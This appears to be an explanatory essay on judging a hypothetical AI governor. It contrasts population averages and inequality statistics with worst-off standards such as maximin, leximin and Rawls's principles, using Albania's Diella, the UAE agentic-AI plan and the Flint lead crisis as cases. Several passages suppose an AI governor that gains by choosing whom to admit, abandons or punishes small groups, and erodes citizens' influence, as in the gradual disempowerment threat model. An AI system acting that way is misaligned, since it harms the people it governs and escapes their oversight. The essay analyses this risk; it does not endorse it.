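# Population averages versus the worst-off in judging whether an AI governor serves everyone

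## What it takes to show that an AI governor serves everyone

An AI governor is an AI system that makes or carries out the main decisions of public administration for a population, such as who receives a benefit, which clinic stays open, whose tax return is audited, and which firm wins a road contract. As of December 2026, no country has one, but some governments have begun to give parts of this work to AI, which raises the question of how to tell whether such a system governs well.

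Indicators are published figures that summarise outcomes for a population, such as life expectancy, mean income or average satisfaction in a survey. They can all rise under an AI governor while a small group loses its income, medical care or freedom, so a rise would not show that the governor served *everyone*, even though most people would call it a success. Economists, philosophers and statisticians have long worked on this problem for human governments, and most of the tools for handling it come from them.

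### How close present practice comes

The best-known candidate for an AI in government is Diella, Albania's "minister" for artificial intelligence. It started in January 2025 as a chatbot on e-Albania, the state's online portal for documents and services. On 11 September 2025, Prime Minister Edi Rama presented it as a member of his new cabinet, put it in charge of public procurement and promised tenders free of corruption. But Kayser-Bril wrote in *AI avatars have been in politics for a decade* that two weeks after the announcement, the system was "not really part of the government", and that a decree of 19 September had made Rama responsible for it.

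Little has changed since. Shehu (2026), in *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania*, described Diella as still technically a chatbot and quoted an IT expert who knew of no public evidence that it had become an autonomous decision-maker. Rama's office likewise said, in a written reply in Transitions' *Albania’s AI Turn* (2026), that Diella takes no administrative or legal decisions on its own and that responsibility stays with whoever uses it. Rama has said that Diella will eventually help to evaluate tenders, but the government had not fully explained how by August 2026, according to IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026). Prosecutors accuse senior officials of the agency that built Diella of rigging tenders, though not the tender for Diella itself. In September, Rama told the UN General Assembly that every public decision must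 have behind it a legal mandate, a human institution and a name that can be called to answer, as Zëri's *Rama* (2026) reported.

The United Arab Emirates is planning a much larger change. In April 2026 its prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, announced a plan to move half of the government's sectors and services within two years to agentic AI, systems that carry out a series of actions without a person directing each one. Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI* gives the purpose as "autonomous execution and decision-making". The following month the government launched its first four agents, including one for procurement and one for auditing taxes, Dubai Media Office announced. By late November the cabinet had approved a strategy and a shared platform on which ministries build and run their agents, Faisal (2026) reported in *UAE Enlists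 17 AI Partners to Run Half Its Government*. In December a new federal decree-law barred AI systems from taking over the decision-making powers of government authorities and required people to review the decisions that AI generates, according to The National's *UAE issues new rules for AI use in federal government* (2026).

So both governments keep a human formally in charge, but how much that matters depends on what the human does. If an official approves hundreds of automated decisions a day and reverses almost none, the AI is in effect governing. A country could therefore acquire an AI governor gradually, without passing a law that appoints one, which is why the definition covers systems that carry out the main decisions as well as those that make them.

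### From "the indicators rose" to "everyone is served"

Albania's account of Diella is a small example of judging an AI governor by totals. Transitions reported that, before the promotion, Rama's office credited the chatbot with 972,000 interactions, 36,000 issued documents and setting a new standard for public administration. There were 27 interactions for every document. Most may have been simple questions that got good answers, or many may have come from people who tried to get a document, failed and gave up. Nobody can tell from the totals whether that happened, or to whom.

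To get from "the indicators rose" to "everyone is served", an observer has to accept four things:

1. The published figures are accurate.
2. They cover everybody whom the governor's decisions affect.
3. Nobody suffered a serious loss while the summary figure improved.
4. The outcomes in the figures are all that being served consists of.

(Whether the governor caused the improvement, or a rise in the oil price did, is a separate matter.)

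In remarks published by Dubai Media Office, Sheikh Mohammed expects AI to "even evaluate results" of the government's work and to introduce improvements in real time. If one system both runs a service and evaluates it, an error in its population data affects both jobs. If the data omit a village, the village gets no service and the evaluation records no complaint from it. The same plan judges ministers partly on how quickly they adopt AI, which rewards speed regardless of who benefits.

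Even an observer with accurate figures can overlook three kinds of people. One is a neglected minority, such as speakers of a small language, patients with a rare disease, or residents of a remote valley. They can be neglected without anyone wishing them harm. Helping them may cost more per person than helping others, so a system that aims for the highest average has a reason to spend the money elsewhere. An analyst who thought to look for these people could usually find them in the data.

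Dissenters whom the governor singles out for punishment are harder to find. They are linked by something they said or did, and they are spread across every region, age group and income band, so the usual statistical tables don't show them as a group. Their losses may also take a form that no indicator records, such as a permit that never arrives or a travel ban. Punishing a few people can also frighten many others into silence. Those people have lost something too, but they may well say they are very satisfied when surveyed.

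Other people are in no dataset at all, because they have no papers or no fixed address, or because whoever drew up the list left them off. A better calculation can't recover them, since every calculation starts from the records. One person can belong to all three kinds, and automated benefit systems have shown that the danger is real.

Even if all of these people appeared in the data and were doing well, that would not show that they had any influence over the governor. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, warn that a state whose administration, policing and courts run on AI might appear "highly efficient and even benevolent", with less crime, less petty corruption, more tax revenue and better services, while its citizens lose the ability to affect what it does. Elections could continue, but politicians would increasingly turn to AI systems for advice on which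 laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing law is. Citizens would find the decisions too complex to criticise, and an AI-powered security service might stop protests before they began. The economy, they argue, could likewise thrive by traditional metrics while people had less and less say over what it produced.

The argument assumes that states look after their citizens partly because they depend on them. Governments have needed people to work, pay taxes and serve as soldiers and officials, which gave even autocrats a reason to keep the population educated and reasonably content. Rentier states, which live on oil revenue or similar income, depend less on their citizens and can be less responsive to them. A state that ran on AI labour would depend on them even less. If this is right, good figures this year are weak evidence about the next decade, because one of the pressures that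 used to keep the figures good has gone.

This is a forecast, and the rentier states are the closest thing to data for it. It is also mainly about citizens in general, and a small minority is in a different position. A state can usually do without the labour and taxes of one per cent of its people, and human governments have persecuted groups of that size many times. Courts, newspapers, and officials who refused orders have sometimes protected such groups. Kulveit and colleagues emphasise the last of these safeguards, which depends on people staffing the bureaucracy and the security forces. An AI governor would remove many of those people from the chain of command, and the change would not show up in life expectancy or mean income, at least at first.

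### Well-being levels

A *well-being level* is a single number for how well a person's life goes, including health, income, freedom, company and whatever else makes life good for that person. It helps in discussing who gains and who loses, but it is a theoretical quantity. Statistical offices publish income, life expectancy and survey answers, each of which captures part of it.

Comparing how well off different people are requires an assumption that economists have long disputed. Lionel Robbins argued in the 1930s that no observation could establish that one person's satisfaction was greater than another's, and that anyone who made such a comparison was making a value judgement. The objection has real force, but if anything it counts more against averages than against attention to the worst-off. Identifying the worst-off person requires only a ranking of whose life is going worse, whereas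 taking an average requires weighing the size of one person's gain against the size of another's loss, in a unit that means the same for both. Mean income has a common unit in money, but the problem returns if it is treated as a measure of well-being, because a euro presumably does more for a hungry person than for a rich one.

The assumption is fairly easy to grant in the cases that matter most. There is surely a fact about whether a contented teacher or nurse lives better than a hungry prisoner, even if there may be none about which of the first two lives better. Self-reports, such as a rating of 7 out of 10, are evidence of a person's well-being level, but sometimes poor evidence, because people who have lived with deprivation for years often come to expect little and rate their lives accordingly.

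### Who counts as worst-off

The *worst-off* are the person or group with the lowest well-being. That definition leaves several choices open, so two honest analysts can reach opposite verdicts on the same government.

One choice is whether to look for the worst-off individual or the worst-off group. Most statistics come by group, such as a region, an age band or an ethnic minority, and group averages can hide the people who are worst off. A district with an average level of 80 may contain a family at 5, while the worst-off district, with an average of 70, has nobody below 60. Looking for the worst-off individual avoids this problem, but any large population includes somebody in terrible trouble through an illness or accident that no government could have prevented, so the lowest individual level may reveal little about how the government behaves.

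Who counts as worst-off also depends on the period being measured. Suppose Ana's well-being is 30 in one decade and 90 in the next, Ben's is 90 and then 30, and Cal's is 50 throughout. Judged one decade at a time, Ana is the worst-off in the first and Ben in the second. Over the full twenty years, Ana and Ben average 60 and Cal averages 50, so Cal is the worst-off despite never having been in last place. Judging whole lives is appealing because some people are poor only while they are students, but it also allows a government to excuse ten dreadful years by pointing to ten good ones.

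We also need to decide whether we are concerned with how low people are or how far they are below everyone else. If the poorest rise from 10 to 15 while the rest rise from 100 to 150, the poorest are better off by half, but the gap has grown from 90 to 135. For hunger or untreated illness, the absolute level seems to matter most. The gap matters more when the harm is exclusion or the power that the rich gain over the poor. But closing the gap is a strange target on its own, because a governor could do it by reducing everyone to 10.

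Finally, who counts as worst off depends on the measure. A wealthy publisher under house arrest ranks last in rights, a farm labourer with full civil rights and hardly any money ranks last in income, and a well-paid woman with failing kidneys ranks last in health. A single measure of well-being has to combine the three, and whoever sets the weights largely decides who ends up at the bottom. Rights are the hardest to include, because many people think that no amount of income makes up for imprisonment without trial. But an analyst who leaves rights out will probably overlook the publisher.

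### A running example

For example, suppose a population is divided into 100 equal blocks, so that in a country of ten million each block has 100,000 people. Before the AI governor takes over, everyone has a well-being level of 100. Some years later, the people in 99 of the blocks have risen to 102, and those in the last block have fallen to 10.

| | Share of the population | Level before | Level after | Change per person |
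|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99 blocks | 99% | 100 | 102 | +2 |
| 1 block | 1% | 100 | 10 | −90 |

Zero on this scale is a life with nothing good in it, so the people at 10 keep a tenth of what they had. Each of them loses 45 times as much as anyone else gains, yet the average still rises. The example also makes some deliberate simplifications. Both levels and differences in level can be compared between people. Everyone within a block has the same level, so the worst-off individuals are also the worst-off group. Everyone is alive and living in the country at both dates.

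A block is a set number of people, who need not live in the same place. The block at 10 could be the residents of a valley where the governor closed the only hospital because too few patients used it. It could also be 100,000 critics of the governor, spread across every town, who have lost their jobs and permits. If it consists of people without papers, the official statistics cover only the other 99 blocks and show everyone at 102.

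## How averages and inequality statistics absorb harm to a small group

Even if the statistical office reaches all 100 blocks of the running example and measures everyone correctly, the average well-being level still rises from 100 to 101.08. That average includes the abandoned block, but the block counts for so little in it that nobody could infer from the average that anyone was abandoned.

### The dilution rule

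If a share *p* of a population of *N* people loses *d* points each and nobody else changes, the total loss is *N* × *p* × *d*, so the average falls by *p* × *d*. A loss of 90 points for one per cent of the people therefore lowers the average by 0.9 points, the same as if everybody had lost 0.9 points.

In the running example, the other 99 blocks gain 2 points each, which adds 1.98 to the average, so the net change is +1.08. Had the governor served the last block as well as the rest, the average would be 102 instead of 101.08. The ruin of 100,000 people in a country of ten million therefore lowers the average by only 0.92 points. Even if everyone in that block had fallen to zero, the average would still be 100.98. If the governor abandoned a second block in the same way, the average would still rise from 100 to 100.16, and it would fall below its starting point only with a third. The median,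 which is the level of the person in the middle, is even less sensitive to the harm. It stays at 102 even if the governor abandons forty-nine blocks.

An analyst might hope to notice the missing 0.92 points. That requires knowing what a good governor would have achieved, and nobody knows this precisely, because harvests, export prices and epidemics also move the average. Say the analyst's best guess for a governor that serves everyone is 102, with a standard deviation of 5 points and the usual bell curve around it. For a governor that abandons one block, the best guess is 101.08, with the same spread. The observed average then turns out to be 101.08, exactly what abandonment predicts. The ratio of the two curves' heights at that point is

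exp(0.92² / (2 × 5²)) ≈ 1.017

so the observation favours "one block was abandoned" over "all were served" by a factor of about 1.02. An analyst who began with even odds would now put the chance of abandonment at 50.4 per cent. Any average above 101.54 would point slightly the other way, even if the block really had been abandoned.

A bigger survey wouldn't help, because the uncertainty is about what good government would have produced, not about what happened. For the same observation to favour abandonment by 20 to 1, the analyst would have to forecast the good governor's average with a standard deviation of about 0.4 points, which is more than ten times as precise as the current forecast.

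### A rising average in which everyone loses

Most people gained in the running example. An average can also rise while every group in the country gets worse off, if the groups' shares of the population change. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox, in which a trend that holds within each group reverses in the combined data.

In a hypothetical country of one million people, half are at level 100 and half at 40, so the average is 70. Over ten years, both groups lose 2 points, while 1.5 million newcomers settle there and live at the same level as the richer group. The richer group now has two million people at 98, four-fifths of the population, and the poorer group has half a million at 38. The average has risen to 0.8 × 98 + 0.2 × 38 = 86.

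The average rises by 16 points because the shift in population shares adds 18 (three-tenths of the population times the original gap of 60) and the losses subtract 2. Every original resident is worse off. The newcomers may have gained a great deal by moving, so the decade may have been good for humanity, but the rise is not evidence that the government treated its existing residents well. The same arithmetic applies if poorer people emigrate or die. A governor that controls residence permits and is judged by the average could improve its results just by choosing whom to admit.

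A standard correction is to hold each group's share at its starting value, as epidemiologists do with age groups when they compare death rates. Here it gives 68, and the fall of 2 points reappears. But the correction works only for groups the analyst thought to separate. If the harmed people are a small part of each group, fixing the shares doesn't reveal the harm to them.

### Flint's water and the ZIP codes

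An average over an area dilutes harm when that area doesn't match the area harmed. In April 2014 the city of Flint, Michigan, with about 99,000 residents, switched its water supply from Detroit's system to the Flint River. The treatment plant used no corrosion control, so lead from old plumbing leached into the tap water. Lead harms the developing brain. At the time, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) recommended action for any child with 5 micrograms or more of lead per decilitre of blood.

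State officials at first found no effect on Flint's children. A geographer who helped show that there was one says the state missed it because it sorted its blood tests by ZIP code. According to The Conversation's *How ZIP codes nearly masked the lead problem in Flint*, a third of the homes with a Flint ZIP code are outside the city and don't use its water. By the dilution rule, a rise of 3 percentage points inside the city, with no change outside it, would appear as a rise of 2 points across the ZIP codes.

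The paediatrician Mona Hanna-Attisha and colleagues compared children's lead tests from January to mid-September 2013 with tests from the same months of 2015. Their September 2015 slides, *Pediatric Lead Exposure in Flint, MI*, show that the share of under-fives with elevated lead rose from 2.5 to 6.3 per cent in the two ZIP codes with high lead in the water. Across all of Flint's ZIP codes it rose from 2.1 to 4.0 per cent, and including the rest of the county would lower those figures to about 1.3 and 2.6 per cent. Sorting the children by home address gives a rise from 2.4 to 4.9 per cent in the city proper and from 4.9 to 15.7 per cent in the worst-hit ward. The increase was therefore nearly 11 percentage points in that ward but only a little over 1 point in the county as a whole.

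A separate CDC analysis, *Blood Lead Levels Among Children Aged <6 Years* (Kennedy, Yard and colleagues, 2016), left out homes on other water systems and also found a rise. Elevated results made up 3.1 per cent of tests in the year before the switch and 5.0 per cent in the eight months after it.

Averaging across ZIP codes was not the only reason the harm was missed, since the doctors' own ZIP-code figures nearly doubled, a statistically significant rise. Michigan's health department, MDHHS (2015), also reported that the share of Flint's young children with elevated lead rose from 4.1 per cent in the third quarter of 2013 to 7.5 per cent in the third quarter of 2014. Blood lead rises every summer, when children pick up more dust and soil, and officials took this for the usual peak. Averaging made that explanation easier to accept because it made the harm look smaller. Yet an analyst in the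 department had tested the seasonal explanation in July 2015. *False Claims About Flint Water* recounts that she found July, August and September 2014 were the only months outside the range expected from earlier years, and wrote that the result warranted further investigation. The rise was visible even though her data covered everyone under 16, rather than the usual under-5s, and the older children diluted the signal further.

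The choice of statistic mattered as well. The average blood lead level of Flint's children rose by about 0.5 micrograms per decilitre, according to the estimate that *The Effects of the Flint water crisis on the educational outcomes* prefers, which is about as much as it changes from winter to summer in a normal year. The share of children above 5 micrograms roughly doubled. (Some local doctors think that the blood tests understate the exposure, so both figures may be too low.)

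The episode almost vanishes over a longer period. In an analysis of 15,817 blood samples, the share of elevated results fell from 11.8 per cent in 2006 to 3.2 per cent in 2016, with a spike in 2014–15 (Medical Xpress, 2018). The decline was real, and anyone who judged the city's government on the whole decade would call it a success. Averaging over time can also harm people directly, as when Australia's Robodebt scheme spread people's yearly income evenly over fortnights and billed them for debts they didn't owe.

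### Counting people below a line

Most governments publish a *headcount ratio*, the share of the population whose income is below a poverty line. The ratio stays the same when a poor person becomes much poorer, because that person was already counted, even though a count of people in serious trouble ought to be more sensitive than an average. In 1976 the economist Amartya Sen proposed two requirements for a poverty measure, both of which the headcount ratio fails. The measure should rise when a poor person loses income and when a poor person gives money to someone less poor.

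Thorbecke, Foster and Greer (1984), in *A Class of Decomposable Poverty Measures*, proposed a family of measures that mostly meets them. Thorbecke had been advising Kenya's government, which wanted to reduce hunger and needed to know how poor its poor were, as well as how many. The formula is

P(α) = (1/n) × Σ ((z − yᵢ) / z)^α

where z is the poverty line, yᵢ is the income of poor person i, n is the size of the whole population, and the sum runs over the poor only. The fraction (z − yᵢ)/z is the person's shortfall as a share of the line. Someone with half the poverty-line income has a shortfall of 0.5.

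The number α, which can be zero or more, sets how much the depth of poverty counts. With α = 0, every poor person counts as 1, and P(0) is the headcount ratio. With α = 1, each poor person counts in proportion to their shortfall below the poverty line, which gives the *poverty gap*. With α = 2, the shortfall is squared, so a person twice as far below the line counts four times as much. Foster, Greer and Thorbecke (2010) point out in *The Foster-Greer-Thorbecke Poverty Measures* that as α grows without limit, only the poorest person matters.

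A variant of the running example, in which the levels are incomes and the poverty line is 50, shows the effect of this choice. Five of the 100 blocks start at 48 and the other 95 at 100. The governor raises the five to 51 and lets one of the others fall from 100 to 10.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Headcount ratio, P(0) | 5% | 1% |
| Poverty gap, P(1) | 0.002 | 0.008 |
| Squared gap, P(2) | 0.00008 | 0.0064 |

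The government can announce that it has cut poverty by four-fifths, even though the poverty gap has quadrupled and the squared gap is eighty times what it was.

Trying to minimize the headcount ratio can also direct money away from the poorest. Bourguignon and Fields (1990), in *Poverty Measures and Anti-Poverty Policy*, worked out how a policymaker with a fixed budget could most reduce each poverty measure. For the headcount ratio, and for any α below 1, all the money should go to the richest of the poor, because they are the cheapest to lift over the line. For any α above 1, it should go to the poorest. When α equals 1, it makes no difference which of the poor receive the money, as long as it lifts nobody above the line. These results assume that the policymaker can only give money. Bourguignon and Fields note that without this assumption, taking money from the poorest to lift people near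 the line would reduce the headcount further.

*A Unified Approach to Measuring Poverty and Inequality* gives an example in which the poverty line is $1,100 and four people are poor: one has $1,000, another has $800, and the last two have $180 between them. A policymaker with $1,000 to spend who wants to cut the headcount would give the first $100 to the richest of the four and the next $300 to the second richest. The remaining $600 can't bring either of the others up to the line, so the policymaker has no reason to spend it. A policymaker who wants to reduce the squared gap would give the whole $1,000 to the two poorest, who would end up with $590 each, but the headcount would still be four.

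Counting how many people fall below the poverty line has some merit. In later work, Bourguignon and Fields argued that being poor may bring a loss beyond the loss from being poorer. They drew on Adam Smith's remark that a labourer needed a linen shirt to appear in public without shame. Someone who can almost afford the shirt still doesn't have one. If crossing the line matters in this way, a measure should give some credit for it, but that hardly justifies ignoring everyone further down.

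A higher α doesn't prevent dilution either. Every measure in the family is an average over the whole population, so a large improvement for many can still cancel a disaster for a few. Lifting ten blocks from 37 to the poverty line would reduce the squared gap slightly more than one block's fall to 10 would increase it. Whoever picks α decides whether to accept that exchange, which may or may not be fair. The measures also exclude harm to anyone who stays above the poverty line, such as a dissident whose income falls from 100 to 55 or the wealthy publisher under house arrest.

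### The Gini coefficient and the Theil index

Inequality statistics cover the whole range of incomes. The best known is the *Gini coefficient*, which is the average income gap between all possible pairs of people, divided by twice the population's average income. It is 0 when everyone has the same income and approaches 1 when one person has all of it.

When there are only two levels, the Gini equals the worse-off group's share of the population minus its share of the total, a form Bourguignon and Fields use. In the running example, the abandoned block has 1 per cent of the people and about 0.1 per cent of the well-being, so the Gini rises from 0 to 0.009. Even if the block had nothing, the Gini would be only 0.01, because with everyone else equal it cannot exceed the harmed group's share of the population. This is the dilution rule in another form. Countries' income Ginis range from roughly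 0.25 to above 0.6, so a change of 0.009 between surveys would attract little attention.

Someone who knows only a society's average and Gini can't tell whether a small group has been badly harmed. A second society with half its people at 99.26 and half at 102.90 would have the same average (101.08) and Gini (0.009) as the running example. But its worst-off would have lost less than one point each, and nobody would be anywhere near 10.

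The *Theil index* separates these two societies better. It takes each person's level as a multiple of the average, x/μ, multiplies that by its own natural logarithm, and averages the results:

T = (1/n) × Σ (xᵢ/μ) × ln(xᵢ/μ)

The index is 0 under perfect equality. It is about 0.0068 in the running example and 0.00016 in the society of two halves, a difference of some forty times. Unfortunately no real country starts from perfect equality. Suppose that ordinary differences in pay and property had already produced an index of 0.2 within the abandoned block and within the rest of the population. Abandoning the block would then raise the national figure from 0.2 to 0.2068. (The Atkinson index, which lets the analyst choose how much extra weight low levels receive, can be made more sensitive.)

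That sum is exact because the Theil index splits into two parts that add up to the whole:

T = Σ sⱼTⱼ + Σ sⱼ ln(μⱼ/μ)

Here sⱼ is group j's share of total income, Tⱼ is the index within the group, and μⱼ is the group's average. The first sum is inequality within groups and the second is inequality between them. Foster and colleagues recall that around 1980 several economists made this kind of split a formal requirement for inequality measures. It helps show how much of a country's inequality is between regions or ethnic groups.

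But the answer depends on how the analyst draws the groups. If the people at 10 all live in one valley, and the analyst compares the valley with the rest of the country, all of the 0.0068 is inequality between groups. If they are critics of the governor, spread evenly over every region, each region has the same average of 101.08. A regional analysis would then put inequality between groups at zero, and a minister could correctly say that no region had been left behind. Each group is also weighted by its share of total income, so inequality among the members of a small, very poor group, however great, has almost no effect on the within-group part.

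### The same figures with different people at the bottom

The average, the Gini, the Theil index and the Foster-Greer-Thorbecke measures all satisfy what economists call *anonymity*, or symmetry. This means that the statistic stays the same if two people swap incomes. Anonymity has a good moral justification, because without it an official could build an index that counted the income of a minister's cousin twice.

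Averages and inequality statistics can be identical for very different histories. Suppose that in every month for a hundred months, 99 blocks are at 102 and one is at 10. In one country, a different block is at the bottom each month, so every block has one terrible month and averages 101.08 over the whole period. In another, the same block is at the bottom every month. Both governments publish the same average and the same Gini coefficient in all hundred months, even though the second country has a permanent underclass.

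Anonymous statistics can also miss punishment. Suppose a governor inherits a country with one very poor group. It raises that group to the level of the majority and, in the same year, takes the jobs and savings of an equal number of its critics in the majority, until they are as poor as the first group was. Each level still has as many people as before, so no anonymous statistic changes.

Following the same people over time solves much of this problem. An analyst who averages each person's level over the hundred months before calculating the Gini gets 0 for the country with rotating bad luck and 0.009 for the one with the underclass, though the second figure is still tiny. The method also needs records that link each person's income from year to year. Many countries lack such records, and a government that punishes dissent could use them to find dissenters.

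### Levelling down

In the running example, the Gini returns to 0 whether the last block rises to 102 or everyone falls to 10, and destroying things is often easier than raising the last block.

Philosophers have argued for decades over whether this is only a defect of the statistic or a problem for the ideal of equality. Parfit's *Equality or Priority?* (1995) gave the problem its usual name, the *Levelling Down Objection*. The objection targets the view that inequality is bad in itself, and not only because it leads to envy, conflict or domination. On that view, removing an inequality must be in one way an improvement, however it happens. Many people find the implications impossible to believe: it would be in one way good if a natural disaster made the better-off as poor as everyone else and helped nobody, and blinding the sighted would be in one way better than leaving some people blind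 and others not.

Most egalitarians reply that equality is only one of the things they value. A world with everyone at 10 is fairer than the running example but far worse overall, because it contains much less well-being. Temkin takes this view in *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection*. He thinks that a world where only some people are blind is in one respect worse than a world where everyone is, but denies that we should blind anyone. He adds that every other ideal would also have terrible results if people pursued nothing else. For example, maximising total well-being could require torturing an innocent person so that enough others gained a little.

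Temkin thinks the objection gets its force from the assumption that one situation cannot be worse than another in any respect unless it is worse for somebody, and he attacks that assumption too. Most people would say something is wrong when wicked people flourish and decent people suffer, even if no one would gain from a change. The assumption also has trouble with policies that affect who is born. If a policy leaves future people with poorer lives, but those people would never have existed without it, the outcome may seem worse even though it may be worse for nobody. Even prioritarians depart from the spirit of the assumption, because they think the same benefit improves the world more when it goes to a worse-off person, though that person gains no more from it than a better-off person would.

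Parfit (2012) did not think that an appeal to the overall verdict was enough. He thought we should reject a moral theory that is wrong about what makes outcomes better, even if it is right about which outcome is better on balance. That seems fair as a point of method. But it doesn't settle the question Temkin had identified as the point of dispute, whether fairness can make an outcome better in some respect when it is better for no one, and people's intuitions about that differ.

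Another view that Parfit describes may be more useful for judging a governor. Some egalitarians object to inequality only when it involves injustice. They don't regret that some people are born healthier than others, and they see nothing good in levelling down, but they object when someone responsible for a distribution wrongly denies some people their share. They could condemn the governor for abandoning the last block without having to welcome the ruin of the other 99. But their objection depends on how the gap came about, and the Gini coefficient is calculated only from the levels people ended up with. It would be 0.009 whether the governor had cut the block off on purpose or had done everything it could after an earthquake struck.

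## Judging by the worst-off: maximin, leximin and guaranteed floors

Averages and inequality statistics can let small gains for many people offset a disaster for a few. An observer can prevent that by judging only by how the worst-off are doing. In the running example, the lowest well-being level falls from 100 to 10, so this observer would reject the governor however much well-being rose in the other 99 blocks.

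### Maximin and leximin

*Maximin*, short for "maximise the minimum", ranks outcomes by the level of the worst-off. If x₁ to xₙ are the levels of n people, the score of an outcome is

W(x) = min(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ)

and the outcome with the higher score is better. The economist Arrow (1973), in *Some Ordinalist-Utilitarian Notes on Rawls's Theory of Justice*, was critical of the rule but acknowledged its advantage over an average, that it needs only a ranking of who is worse off than whom.

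Maximin depends only on the lowest level, so the score would be the same as in the running example if all 100 blocks fell to 10. *Leximin* removes that defect by breaking ties. It compares the lowest levels in two outcomes, then the second lowest if those are equal, and so on until two levels differ. The outcome with the higher level at that point is better. Shenoy and Martin describe a version that compares representative members of economic classes instead of individuals. In the running example the lowest block is at 10 and the next is at 102, so leximin ranks it above the outcome in which every block is at 10.

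Ties matter most when the governor can't help the worst-off. Suppose an incurable disease holds one block at 10 whatever the governor does. The governor could then push any number of other blocks down to 10 without changing its maximin score, but leximin would rank the outcome lower with each one.

Neither rule limits how much other people may lose to help the worst-off. Both rank an outcome with everyone at 11 above the running example, even though 99 blocks would each lose 91 points and one would gain 1.

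### Rawls's two principles

The best-known argument for attending to the worst-off comes from the philosopher Rawls (1999), in *A Theory of Justice*, first published in 1971. He imagined people choosing the principles of their society from behind a *veil of ignorance*. They know the general facts of economics and psychology, but not their own class, talents, religion or aims, so none of them can tailor the principles to suit their own position.

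He argued that they would choose two principles. The first gives everybody the same basic liberties, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* lists as including freedom of conscience, speech and association, equal political rights, and freedom from arbitrary arrest. The second allows social and economic inequalities only if they attach to positions that everyone has a fair chance to reach and bring the greatest benefit to the least advantaged. This last requirement is called the *difference principle*.

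The difference principle is narrower than maximin applied to well-being. It applies to a society's basic institutions, such as its system of property and taxation, not to each decision an official makes. It compares typical social positions, so the single worst-off individual doesn't decide the result. It compares them by *primary goods* rather than happiness. Primary goods are things that are useful for almost any plan of life, such as rights, opportunities, income and the social conditions for self-respect.

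The basic liberties come first in a strict ranking, so a government may restrict one only to strengthen the system of liberties that everyone shares, and never to raise incomes. This protects dissenters in a way that the difference principle alone would not. In the principle's simplest form, the least advantaged are the class with the lowest income and wealth, which doesn't include the wealthy publisher under house arrest. A governor could lock up every wealthy critic without lowering the position of the poorest, but it would still violate the equal liberties, and no gain for the poor could make up for that.

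Arrow pointed out that this ranking rests on an empirical judgement that people would refuse to trade liberty for income once they reached a certain level of wealth. If everyone felt that way, he added, a utilitarian summing satisfactions would also put liberty first. But the utilitarian would then maximise the *sum* of liberties, which could rise if silencing a small sect gave the majority more freedom, and equal liberty rules that out. The qualification about wealth is a weak point, because a governor of a poor country could claim that it was too early for free speech.

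### Harsanyi's objections

Choosing by maximin means picking the option whose worst outcome is better than that of any other option. Rawls thought this sensible only when the choosers have little basis for estimating probabilities, are content with the level that the cautious option guarantees, and could not accept the risks of the alternatives. He argued that these conditions hold behind the veil of ignorance. His two principles of justice guarantee a satisfactory life in every position, whereas maximising average well-being might permit serious violations of some people's liberty for the benefit of the rest. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he later put little weight on the condition about probabilities and relied on the other two.

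In *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* (1975), the economist John Harsanyi attacked the argument. He imagined a New Yorker with two job offers, a tedious and badly paid one at home and an excellent one in Chicago that requires a flight the next day. Because the plane might crash, somebody who judged each option by its worst outcome would have to take the bad job, and could never cross a street either.

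Harsanyi's other cases concern morality instead of prudence. In one, two patients have pneumonia, and there is only enough antibiotic for one of them. One patient is otherwise healthy, and the other has terminal cancer and would gain a few months. Harsanyi took the difference principle to favour the cancer patient, who is worse off, but thought most people would treat the healthy one. In another case, a society has money left after meeting everyone's material needs. It can teach higher mathematics to someone with exceptional talent and a passion for the subject, or pay for training that would bring a severely disabled person a trivial improvement, such as being able to tie shoelaces. He thought the difference principle gave the wrong answer here too.

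Harsanyi's alternative was for people behind the veil to assume an equal chance of being anyone. If the n members of a society have utilities u₁ to uₙ, the expected utility of joining it is

(1/n) × (u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ)

which is simply the average. Chung (2022), in *When utilitarianism dominates justice as fairness*, notes that Harsanyi had a moral reason for the equal odds as well as a technical one, because they give everybody's interests the same weight. If the levels in the running example are these utilities, a chooser would expect 101.08 under the governor and 100 without it, and would accept a one per cent chance of ruin.

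Rawls said that this reasoning requires people with no aversion to risk. Arrow disagreed, because Harsanyi's utilities already include whatever aversion to risk people have. Suppose U is a person's well-being level, and the chooser's utility is −U⁻ᵃ, where a larger a means more caution. With a = 1, the total over the 100 blocks is −1.00 before the governor takes over and about −1.07 afterwards, so this chooser would reject the governor even at equal odds. As a grows without limit, the choices become those of maximin. Arrow concluded that maximin is a limiting case of Harsanyi's view and that the dispute is largely about how cautious to be.

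### How far the replies succeed

The example of the flight to Chicago is fairly easy to answer because it doesn't meet the conditions under which Rawls recommended caution. Airlines' accident rates are known and very low, and the New Yorker has good reason to want more than the job at home. The choice of a society's principles is also permanent, so someone who ends up in a persecuted minority can't choose again. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares caution in this case to buying insurance. Even a person who enjoys gambling should be careful, because they might never get the chance to gamble if they are born into a repressive society.

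Rawls (1974), in *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, also separated maximin as a standard of fairness from maximin as a rule for choosing under uncertainty, calling them "two very different things", and offered reasons for the standard that do not depend on the rule. He replied to the examples of the patients and the mathematician that the principle was for large-scale institutions, not for a doctor deciding whom to treat. Harsanyi answered in a postscript that it would be strange for basic moral principles to change with the number of people involved.

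Harsanyi's answer seems too quick, since a rule can suit a constitution and be useless in a hospital ward. But Rawls did not apply his principle to decisions about who gets treatment, which clinic stays open or who receives a benefit, and such decisions would make up much of an AI governor's work. Anyone who scores them by maximin therefore can't use Rawls's reply to Harsanyi's cases and has to find another.

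More recent work has derived other rules from the veil of ignorance. According to Chung, the philosopher Lara Buchak assumes that people behind the veil are reasonably averse to risk and arrives at an intermediate view, a form of prioritarianism in which everyone's well-being counts but that of the relatively worse-off counts for more. H. Orri Stefánsson reaches another intermediate view by assuming that they dislike unknown odds. These results can be read, as Stefánsson himself suggests, as showing that the veil can't settle the matter, because the rule it yields depends so heavily on small modelling choices.

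### A billion dollars against a penny

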